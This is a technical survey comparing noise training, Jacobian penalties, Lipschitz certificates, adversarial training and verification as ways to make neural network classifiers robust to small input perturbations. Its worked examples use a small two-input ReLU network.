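# Training neural networks to resist small input changes: noise, Jacobian penalties, Lipschitz constraints, certified training and randomised smoothing compared

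## Local robustness and how it is measured

A neural network classifier gives an input, such as an image, a score for each possible class and predicts the class with the highest score. Many trained classifiers change their prediction when someone alters the input too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two groups that published independently in 2013. Battista Biggio's group showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by solving a minimisation problem to find the change to the input. Christian Szegedy's group found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". Adversarial examples rarely arise by chance, so tests with ordinary noise tend to miss them.

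A network is locally robust at an input if its prediction stays the same for every input within a stated distance of it. The inputs within that distance form the perturbation ball, which has radius ε. Both the definition and any robustness figure based on it depend on the distance measure used.

### Two ways to measure a change

The ℓ2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate, so an ℓ2 ball is round. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, which makes an ℓ∞ ball a box.

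The difference grows with the number of inputs. CIFAR-10 is a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 inputs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The usual ℓ∞ radius on this set is 8/255. A corner of the ℓ∞ box changes every input by 8/255, so its ℓ2 distance from the centre is √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

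A common ℓ2 radius for the same images is 0.5. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested published defences at both settings. Neither set contains the other, because the ℓ2 ball falls far short of the corners of the box but allows a change of 0.5 to one colour value, about 16 times what the box allows. The largest box that fits inside the ball has a radius of only about 2.3/255. A network that scores 70% at one setting therefore can't be ranked against another that scores 50% at the other from those scores alone.

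### A network small enough to solve by hand

With two inputs, exact distances are within reach of pencil and paper. Take the network

m(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1,

where ReLU(z), the most common building block of modern networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The sign of m is the predicted class, and the points where m = 0 form the decision boundary. Each ReLU is either active (passing its value on) or inactive (returning 0), which divides the plane into four regions with a simple formula in each:

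- Where x1 ≥ |x2|, both are active and m = 2x1 − 1.
- Where x2 ≥ |x1|, only the first is active and m = x1 + x2 − 1.
- Where −x2 ≥ |x1|, only the second is active and m = x1 − x2 − 1.
- Where x1 ≤ −|x2|, neither is active and m = −1.

The boundary consists of a vertical segment from (½, −½) to (½, ½) and two diagonal rays that run left from its ends, one upwards along x1 + x2 = 1 and one downwards along x1 − x2 = 1.

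At the point A = (1, 0), m = 1. If each coordinate changes by less than 0.5, x1 stays above 0.5 and |x2| stays below 0.5, so m = 2x1 − 1 stays positive. The point (0.5, 0) is on the boundary and is 0.5 from A in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, so the true distance from A to the boundary is 0.5 in ℓ∞. It is also 0.5 in ℓ2, because an ℓ2 ball lies inside the ℓ∞ box of the same radius.

At B = (−1, 0), m = −1. The vertical segment is 1.5 away in both norms, and the rays are nearer. To reach the upper ray, x1 + x2 must increase from −1 to 1. A change of at most t in each coordinate increases the sum by at most 2t, so t must be at least 1. A change of Euclidean length r increases it by at most √2·r, so r must be at least √2. The change (1, 1) has the smallest possible size in both norms and leads to (0, 1), which is on the ray. The lower ray is equally far by symmetry. The true distance from B is therefore √2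 ≈ 1.41 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞.

### The margin certificate

Networks with thousands of inputs can't be drawn this way, but a bound on how steeply the scores can change still gives a safe distance. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. For the example network it has a single row, equal to (2, 0) at A and (0, 0) at B. It describes the function only very close to a point. At B it is zero even though there is a boundary at distance 1. For this reason, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) warn in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that a small gradient at the input gives a false sense of security.

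The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that, between any two inputs in the whole input space, the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. For the example network, L = 2 in both norms.

The remaining ingredient is the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. With two classes and a single score m, the margin is |m|. Suppose some input x′ lies on the boundary or beyond it. Then m(x′) is zero or has the opposite sign to m(x), so the two values differ by at least |m(x)|. By the definition of L they differ by at most L times the distance between x and x′. That distance must therefore be at least

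|m(x)| / L.

No input closer than this distance can change the prediction. A proof of this for a given input and radius is called a certificate. At A the formula gives 1/2 = 0.5, which is the true distance. At B it also gives 0.5, but the true distances are 1.41 and 1. The formula underestimates them because the steep slope that determines L is well away from B.

With more than two classes, L describes the whole list of scores, and an attacker gains by lowering one score and raising another at once. When the list moves by a Euclidean length d, the difference between two of its entries can change by up to √2·d. The certified ℓ2 radius is accordingly

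margin / (√2·L),

the form that Tsuzuku and colleagues proved. If one measures both inputs and scores in ℓ∞, each score can move by the full amount, and the factor √2 becomes 2 in the general version that Brau and colleagues give.

The formula takes one evaluation of the network once L is known. L is hard to compute exactly, so the usual substitute is an upper bound, found by multiplying the constants of the separate layers. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that, for an ordinarily trained image network, this bound was about 40 times the global Lipschitz constant. Using the global constant instead of a local one for each image's neighbourhood added a factor of only 1.13, and the remaining gap to the smallest change that fooled the network was a factor of 1.82. These figures are rough because they depend on the steepest slopes and smallest perturbations that a search found, but they suggest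 that most of the looseness comes from the bound on L.

### Adversarial training

The standard method for making networks harder to fool offers no certificate. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input with correct class y, and S for the allowed changes, such as an ℓ∞ box. L in this formula is the loss, which grows as the scores favour the wrong class, and E is the average over the data. The inner part finds the allowed change to each input that gives the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under those changes.

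Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner part. PGD starts from a random point in the perturbation ball and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It moves every coordinate a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, puts the point back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. An ordinary training step then updates the weights using the resulting input.

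An attack ends on one of the allowed points, so the loss there is a lower bound on the worst loss. For the same reason, empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a set of attacks, is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

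The example network shows how a search can miss an input in the other class. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.2 around B crosses the boundary, but a search that starts at B never moves because the gradient there is zero. From a random start in the ball, small gradient steps reach the other class about one time in three. Nearly all the remaining starts land in the flat region and stay there. Someone who tried only one start would probably record B as robust at this radius, although it is not.

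Published figures have had the same problem on a larger scale. Croce and Hein combined four different attacks into a fixed test, AutoAttack, and ran it on 49 published models that use no randomness. For all but one model, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. Adversarial training held up fairly well. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. The model's clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images it classifies correctly, is 87.14%.

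### Gradient masking

The largest drops had a common cause, gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the inputs that fool the network. The scale of the scores alone can produce it. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 changes no prediction, but it pushes the predicted class's probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual training loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein studied a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. It kept 79.67% accuracy against their gradient attack on the usual loss, but 40.22% against all four attacks together. For another model, the figures were 89.48% and 0.00%.

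Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some contained a step with no usable derivative, which the researchers replaced with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Others added randomness, which they averaged out over many draws. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. They judged that adversarial training does not rely on masking.

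They also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- Attacks still fail on some inputs when the allowed change has no limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger radius does not raise the success rate.

The absence of these signs is only weak evidence that a defence does not mask gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that some masked defences show none of the usual signs, and they object to treating the list as a sufficient test. Attacks that use no gradients remain a useful check. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies such an attack to a range of older classifier types and reports masking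 in a single model.

### Verification

A verifier is a program that tries to prove whether a network is locally robust at a given input and radius. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves robustness or returns a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown". It typically replaces each ReLU with simpler upper and lower bounds and computes the lowest margin these bounds allow anywhere in the ball. A positive value proves that the network is robust there, but a negative value may mean either that the network is not robust or that the bounds are too loose.

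The four-region calculation above is a complete verification done by hand. Larger networks can need far more computation, because a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ such cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built an early complete verifier that avoided most of the splitting and proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. They also argued that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size.

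Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The original argument relied on guessing a counterexample and checking it, without a proof that the guess could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active, which leaves a linear program that can be solved quickly. They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The two-input example is a network of this kind and is easy only because it has two ReLUs.

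Current tools combine the two approaches. They start with bounds that are quick to compute. Where these fail, they split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases and bound each case again, a procedure known as branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading tools in that year's competition all worked this way. Hard cases remain even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One set of 60 test problems on such networks includes 18 that the eventual winner had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds each. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, likewise say that difficult properties often cannot be settled with a reasonable amount of computation.

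Verifiers also have software faults. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample they had claimed. The winner did so once, and an unfinished prototype did so 955 times. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact real arithmetic while a deployed network computes with finite precision. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples very close to the boundary can appear or vanish depending on the details of the arithmetic.

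### Measured, proven, and proven up to a chance of error

Robustness figures in the literature rest on one of three kinds of evidence. Networks trained with noisy inputs, Jacobian penalties or adversarial training are normally tested against attacks, so a better attack may lower the measured figure. Robustness can be proved for each input when a network has a fixed Lipschitz constant or was trained against proven bounds. Randomised smoothing, which takes the most frequent answer under random input noise, gives a proof with a small stated probability of being wrong, because the frequencies are estimated from a finite sample.

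A proof of local robustness shows only that a network's prediction stays the same within a ball around an input. As Brau and colleagues stress, a network can be certified at an input it confidently misclassifies, and it is then wrong throughout the ball. Certified accuracy, the usual summary figure, is therefore the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at the stated radius. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, since an input without a certificate may still be robust.

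When a model has both a certified accuracy and an accuracy under attack, its true robust accuracy lies between the two. For one network trained for certified robustness on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a certified accuracy of 93.32% at ℓ∞ radius 0.3. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, leaving a gap of 0.64 percentage points.

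## Training on randomly perturbed inputs

Adding random noise to the training inputs takes the least computation of any way to train a network to resist small input changes. The training program adds fresh noise each time the network processes an input and leaves the label unchanged. The noise is usually drawn independently for each coordinate from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The method doesn't require computing adversarial attacks or bounds, and it takes about as long as ordinary training.

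Noise training is older than the work on adversarial examples and was first used to stop networks from fitting individual training points too closely. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out how it changes the function a network learns.

### Noise as a penalty on slope

Bishop's result follows from a Taylor expansion. Take a network f with one output, a target y and the squared error (f(x) − y)². For a small noise vector ξ,

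f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f·ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ,

where ∇f is the gradient at x and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Now subtract y, square the result and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of ξ average to zero. The square of ∇f·ξ averages to σ²‖∇f‖², and ξᵀHξ averages to σ² tr(H), where tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. To order σ², the average error is therefore

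(f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f‖² + σ²(f(x) − y)·tr(H).

The last term in Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ that does not follow from the expansion, but his conclusion does not depend on that factor.

The middle term penalises steep slopes at the training inputs. The last term depends on curvature and can be negative, so it is unsuitable as a penalty by itself. Bishop showed that it drops out at the minimum when the noise is small, the data are plentiful, and the network is flexible enough to fit the average target at every x. The best function then differs from that average by order σ². The last term multiplies this difference by another σ², so it is of order σ⁴ and negligible. Individual errors may still be large, as long as they average out at each x. The argument does not cover a network partway through training or one trained on few examples.

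In the two-input example network, the curvature is zero inside each of the four regions. At A = (1, 0) the gradient is (2, 0), so noise with σ = 0.1 adds 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 to the squared error. This figure is almost exact because the nearest edge of the region is seven standard deviations away. At B = (−1, 0) the gradient is zero and the same noise adds almost nothing to the error, so it creates no pressure during training to move the boundary near B.

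Bishop derived a different penalty for the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use. For a network that outputs a probability p, the penalty is proportional to ‖∇p‖²/(p(1 − p)), which equals p(1 − p)‖∇s‖² if p is the logistic function of a score s. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the penalty on the score's slope is much weaker at inputs that the network classifies confidently.

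Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, obtained a related equivalence without assuming small noise. They studied a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training sets only the output weights. With many noisy copies of each input, training on them is equivalent to training on clean inputs with a modified activation function and a weighted penalty on the squared output weights. Simulations with 180 copies per input and noise as strong as the data agreed closely with this prediction. The result requires Gaussian inputs and rests on a conjecture that they tested but did not prove. It concerns errors on new data, not robustness to attack.

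### Why random noise is a weak opponent

Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d inputs of a linear score w·x + b typically moves the score by only about σ‖w‖. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, but most of it is perpendicular to w and has no effect. An attacker who takes a step of the same length along w moves the score by σ√d‖w‖, which is √d times as far, or about 55 times for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

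*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves this √d relation for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to nonlinear classifiers with nearly flat decision boundaries. They also considered an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, which is only about 10 times as long when m is 1% of d.

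Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four image networks, using 1,000 samples for each. At m = d/100, the perturbations they found were on average 4% to 10% longer than predicted. They did not test single random directions, for which the proof requires a much flatter boundary. On CIFAR-10, a ball with a radius more than 15,000 times the input's distance from the boundary would have to fit against either side of the boundary without crossing it. For one network, the two-dimensional slices they plotted were flat enough to meet the condition at m = d/1000.

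A network's error rate under noise does still carry information about its nearest error. For a linear boundary, if a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an input falls on the wrong side, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is

−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. The formula puts the nearest error at distance 0.23, whereas a typical noise vector on CIFAR-10 has length 5.54, more than 20 times as much. At A in the example network, an error rate of 1% needs σ ≈ 0.215, and the formula then gives the true distance of 0.5.

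Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results lay close to the linear prediction. They concluded that adversarial examples are no closer to the test images than expected from the networks' errors in noise.

However, noise training mainly raised the amount of noise that a network tolerated, while adversarial training mainly raised the distance to the nearest error. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small, deliberately chosen perturbations better than an ordinary one but did not do better in noise.

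A further theorem holds for a boundary of any shape. If the network misclassifies a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This limits robustness around the noisy copies but not around the original image. Noise training does not remove the limit, because its benefit only partly carries over to new images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.15 that reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images. If an image had that test error rate of 22.5%, at least half of its noisy copies would be within 0.11 of an error.

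### Gains on corrupted images and gains under attack

Ford and colleagues also trained an ImageNet network with noise, drawing a new σ between 0 and 0.4 for each image. They tested it on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies common kinds of image damage at five levels of severity. Some of the accuracies, averaged over the five levels, were:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|
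| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

The average across the 11 corruptions other than Gaussian noise, which was used in training, rose from 45.0% to 52.6%. Two of the 11 are other types of noise, and without them the gain shrinks from 7.6 percentage points to about 3.0. Noise training therefore helps most with corruptions that resemble the training noise, but it makes fog and low contrast harder to handle.

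Even the gain on Gaussian noise depended on how the images were stored. The figures above come from images corrupted in memory, but the public version of the benchmark stores images as JPEGs, and compression slightly alters the noise. On those files, accuracy under Gaussian noise was 40.3% with noise training and 36.6% without. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% on the in-memory images to 10% on the compressed ones, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

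Gains from noise training are smaller under attack. Ford and colleagues ran PGD with 100 steps and described the improvement as moderate; adversarial training did better. In *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) list two earlier groups that reported noticeable gains from noise, but add that Carlini and Wagner re-tested one of those defences and found its gains small compared with adversarial training. This is expected from the √d argument, because noise at a tolerable strength trains the network against only a short step in the worst direction.

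A shortage of data may explain part of the weakness. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) uses a controlled visual task with a known correct boundary and enough images to approximate unlimited data. Ordinary training still left adversarial examples almost everywhere, many of them obvious mistakes. Adversarial errors fell by 90% when perturbations had to keep the image within the set of natural inputs for the task. Noise training had a similar effect without that restriction. The remaining errors were mostly near the correct boundary, where people also find the images difficult. Real image sets are far smaller relative to the variety they must cover, so the result may not carry over.

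### Noise inside the network and at test time

Noise can also enter at a later layer. In *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*, Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022) added a node that outputs a random number and feeds it into a layer through trainable weights. When the noise is weak and the batches of training examples are large, its main effect is to penalise the curvature of the loss with respect to that layer's inputs. Training can also shrink the noise node's weights, whereas noise that is already part of the image has no separate weights to shrink.

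Levi and colleagues compared the method with ordinary noise training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Both methods performed about equally well at a test noise of σ = 0.4, the strength used for the ordinary noise training, but the network with the noise node was clearly more accurate on clean images. The improvement was largest when the injected noise was nearly strong enough to make training fail, far outside the range where the weak-noise calculation applies. It was also largest for unstructured random noise, and Levi and colleagues claim only partial protection against other shifts in the data.

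Some defences from the late 2010s added noise at test time as well as during training. Random self-ensembles added noise layers to the network and averaged its predictions over several runs. Parametric noise injection learned the strength of the noise in each layer during adversarial training. Unlike randomised smoothing, neither method provided certified robustness.

Such networks give a different gradient on each run, so an attack that uses a single run per step may follow mostly noise. Averaging the gradient over k runs reduces the random part by a factor of √k. Suppose the example network adds noise with σ = 0.5 to its input. At B, both ReLUs stay inactive in about 85% of runs, and the gradient is then zero. The average over many runs is about (0.16, 0), which points towards the boundary. An attacker who relied on one run would usually have no direction to follow, and the network would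 seem more robust than it is.

Athalye and colleagues used averaged gradients to attack randomised defences, including one that resized and padded each image at random before classification. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences, including this one, on images with Gaussian noise. Later attacks had already disproved the apparent robustness of these defences, and none of them improved accuracy on the noisy images. The test uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort it, and it would have revealed the defences' weakness with little computation.

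### When random noise is enough

In some problems outside classification, random noise can provably replace an attacker's perturbations during training. Krainovic and colleagues studied inverse problems, which involve reconstructing a signal, such as an image, from an imperfect measurement. They call training with noise "jittering", and their main theorem concerns denoising, where the measurement is the signal plus random noise.

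The signal is Gaussian and lies in a d-dimensional subspace of a larger space. The estimator multiplies the measurement by a symmetric matrix, and an attacker may add any vector of ℓ2 length up to ε. The aim is to minimise the average, over signals and measurement noise, of the largest squared error the attacker can cause. Krainovic and colleagues proved that, as d grows, the best estimator of this form projects the measurement onto the subspace and multiplies it by a factor α. Scale the signal so that its expected squared length is 1, and let v be the expected squared length of the measurement noise within the subspace. For ε below 1,

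α = (1 − ε√v / √(1 + v − ε²)) / (1 + v).

Jittering leads to an estimator of the same form. If the added training noise has expected squared length j within the subspace, its factor is

α = 1 / (1 + v + j).

For every ε below 1, some value of j makes the two factors equal, and jittering with that value gives exactly the worst-case-optimal estimator. With v = 0.16 and ε = 0.3, for example, α is 0.862 without an attacker and 0.762 with one, and jittering with j = 0.152 also reduces α to 0.762. This lowers the worst-case error from about 0.397 to 0.379 but raises the error without an attack from 0.138 to 0.150.

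This estimator shrinks every direction in the subspace by the same factor, and the error includes all of them. Random noise therefore does about as much damage as a chosen perturbation of similar length, so the √d gap does not arise. A linear classifier, by contrast, responds to only one direction, so most of the noise does not affect it.

The equivalence depends on this symmetry. If the measurement process weakens some parts of the signal more than others, as blurring does, the best defence treats directions differently, so noise of equal strength in every direction is generally no longer optimal. In linear simulations of such cases, Krainovic and colleagues found a small gap between training with this noise and the optimal estimator. The optimal estimator in that comparison is a conjecture, though it agreed with their numerical results. For ε above 1, the attacker can cancel the whole signal,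 and the best estimator returns zero.

Krainovic and colleagues then trained U-nets, a standard type of network for image reconstruction, on three tasks. For denoising colour photographs, networks trained with jittering were about as robust to a gradient attack as adversarially trained ones and had a lower error without an attack. Jittering and ordinary training each took 3.0 GPU hours, while adversarial training took 9.7. The noise level needed tuning for each attack strength, and the best values were close to those the theory predicted. At larger attack strengths, jittering tended to produce smoother images. For removing blur and for reconstructing knee scans from incomplete MRI data, jittering did better than ordinary training but worse than adversarial training.

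The proof covers only linear estimators and ℓ2 perturbations, so these network results are empirical. Krainovic and colleagues also cite a study in which Gandikota and colleagues used ℓ∞ perturbations and found that a deblurring network remained sensitive to attack after training with noise at a constant level.

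## Penalising the Jacobian

Training on slightly noisy inputs penalises steep slopes as a side effect. A training program can also compute the slope at each training input and add it to the loss, which gives direct control over the strength of the penalty. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, use the form

L(θ, x, y) + (λ/2)·‖J(x)‖F²,

averaged over the training examples. L is the ordinary classification loss, J(x) is the Jacobian of the class scores at x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

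For a linear classifier, J is the weight matrix, so the penalty equals weight decay, which penalises squared weights. In deeper networks, the two penalties have different effects. In an MNIST test by Hoffman and colleagues, weight decay reduced the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 4.6, and the Jacobian penalty reduced it to 1.1. Clean accuracy was 98.9% without either penalty and 99.0% with the Jacobian penalty. The method works with any differentiable network. Researchers have since applied similar penalties to robot policies.

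### The slope of the scores and the slope of the loss

Many methods penalise the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead. For the cross-entropy loss, the chain rule gives

∇L = Jᵀ(p − y),

where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. When the network is confident and correct, p − y is close to zero. The loss gradient can then be tiny even though the Jacobian is large, as Wu and Li (2024) point out in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*.

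At A = (1, 0) in the example network, the Jacobian has length 2 and the gradient of the logistic loss has length 0.54. Multiplying m by 10 does not move the decision boundary, but it raises the Jacobian's length to 20 and reduces the loss gradient's length to about 0.0009. Training can therefore reduce a loss-gradient penalty at correctly classified inputs by scaling up the network's scores, which can also cause gradient masking.

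The Jacobian penalty has the opposite loophole, since dividing m by 10 divides the squared Jacobian by 100, again without moving the boundary. The classification loss discourages this because it rises as the margin shrinks. Finlay and Oberman (2019) note more generally in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* that a smaller slope is useless if the margin shrinks in proportion.

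A third variant, the cross-Lipschitz penalty, applies to the differences between the gradients of every pair of class scores. These differences determine when one score overtakes another. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, preferred the plain Jacobian partly because it takes less computation. With 1,000 classes, there are 499,500 pairs but only 1,000 gradients.

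### Matching the penalty to the attack

To first order, a change δ to the input changes the loss by δ·∇L. If δ has ℓ2 length at most ε, the largest possible increase is ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. If an attacker can instead change each coordinate by up to ε (an ℓ∞ attack), the loss rises most when every coordinate moves by ε in the direction that increases it. The increase is then ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. An ℓ2 penalty on the gradient therefore naturally matches ℓ2 attacks, and an ℓ1 penalty matches ℓ∞ attacks.

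At the point (0, 2) in the example network, the gradient of m is (1, 1), which has an ℓ2 norm of √2 and an ℓ1 norm of 2. So an ℓ2 step of 0.1 can change m by about 0.14, while changing both coordinates by 0.1 can change it by 0.2.

Finlay and Oberman also explain why some penalties square the norm. The unsquared norm approximates an attacker limited to a fixed radius, while the squared norm corresponds to an attacker who may move the input any distance but is penalised by an amount that grows with the square of that distance.

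For a whole Jacobian, the relevant ℓ2 quantity is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input change. With K classes, the Frobenius norm is between 1 and √K times the spectral norm. Wu and Li use the Frobenius norm because computing the spectral norm of a large matrix takes a lot of computation. Against ℓ∞ attacks, they penalise the sum of the absolute values of all the Jacobian's entries.

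### Computing the penalty

An ordinary training step takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass, which finds how each weight affects the loss. A gradient penalty needs a backward pass to find the slope at the input and further computation to find how each weight affects that slope. This procedure, called double backpropagation, dates from 1991 work by Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) count two passes per step for ordinary training, five for a loss-gradient penalty and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps.

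The Jacobian of the scores costs more because each of its K rows needs its own backward pass. Hoffman and colleagues avoid this with random projections. They draw a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per class, and compute the gradient of the single number v·z, where z is the list of scores. That gradient is vᵀJ. For any fixed vector u, the average of (v·u)² over all directions of v is ‖u‖²/K. Applying this to each column of J shows that

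K·‖vᵀJ‖²

equals ‖J‖F² on average. Their printed estimator leaves out the factor K, but their algorithm includes it. One random vector per image is enough in practice, because the errors partly cancel across a batch. In an MNIST test with batches of 100, the accuracy and Jacobian norm were nearly identical to those from the exact calculation.

Finlay and Oberman replace double backpropagation with finite differences. Let d be the loss gradient scaled to length 1, and h a small step such as 0.01. The squared slope is approximately

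[(L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h]².

The program finds d with one backward pass and then treats it as fixed. Ordinary backpropagation through the two loss values gives the weight updates. On CIFAR-10 networks, this method was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

| Method | Passes beyond ordinary training | Training time relative to ordinary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score Jacobian | K backward, plus derivatives through them | grows with K | Hoffman and colleagues |
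| One random projection | 1 backward, plus derivatives through it | 1.3 (MNIST) to about 2 (CIFAR-10) | Hoffman and colleagues |
| Double backpropagation, loss gradient | 3 | 2.5 (ImageNet) | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
| Finite differences | 1 forward and 1 backward, plus a longer final backward pass | 1.6 to 1.7 (ImageNet), 2.5 (CIFAR-10) | Finlay and Oberman |
| Adversarial training, 3 PGD steps | 6 | 3.9 (ImageNet) | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
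| Adversarial training, 7 PGD steps | 14 | 5.3 to 5.9 (CIFAR-10) | Finlay and Oberman |

The times come from different networks and hardware, so only comparisons within one source and one dataset are reliable.

### An approximate bound on the adversarial loss

Wu and Li argue that training with the Jacobian penalty minimises an approximate upper bound on the worst loss in the perturbation ball. For ℓ2 attacks of radius ε, the argument has four steps:

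1. Replace the worst loss with its first-order approximation, L(x) + ∇L·δ, where δ is the worst perturbation.
2. The second term is at most ε‖∇L‖, because δ has length at most ε.
3. By the chain rule, ‖∇L‖ is at most the spectral norm of J times the length of p − y. That length never exceeds √2, and the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so the second term is at most ε·√2·‖J‖F.
4. Any number a satisfies a ≤ ½ + ½a². Taking a = √2·‖J‖F gives the bound L(x) + ε/2 + ε‖J‖F².

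The same reasoning for ℓ∞ attacks gives L(x) plus ε times the sum of the absolute entries of J.

The bound is only approximate, for three reasons. Step 1 drops every term beyond the first order, so the result bounds the first-order approximation of the worst loss, not the worst loss itself. The training loss also omits the constant ε/2, which doesn't affect the weights but means that the remaining expression may be lower than the worst loss. Finally, Wu and Li consider the penalty too strong and multiply it by an adjustable factor. With the values used in their tests, between about 0.02 and 0.2, even the first-order bound no longer holds in general.

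The first gap appears at B = (−1, 0), where the Jacobian is zero and the training loss is therefore 0.31 for every ε. A point within ℓ2 distance 1.5 of B lies across the boundary and has a loss of 0.76.

Wu and Li tested the penalty on five-layer ReLU networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images. It raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ℓ2 radius 0.5 from 69.2% to 87.6%, and clean accuracy from 89.5% to 93.6%. In the runs they plotted, the loss under attack stayed below the penalised loss throughout training. However, PGD finds only a lower bound on the worst loss, so these runs do not establish that the penalised loss is an upper bound. Any penalty also has more room to improve accuracy with 1,000 training images than with the full 60,000.

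### Why the penalty gives no certificate

The Jacobian at an input suggests how far away the boundary is. If the score m continued along a straight line, it would reach zero at distance

|m| / ‖∇m‖.

At A the estimate is 1/2 = 0.5, which is correct. At B the gradient is zero, so the estimate is infinite, but the true ℓ2 distance is √2. Neither a penalty nor training noise applied at B pushes the boundary away.

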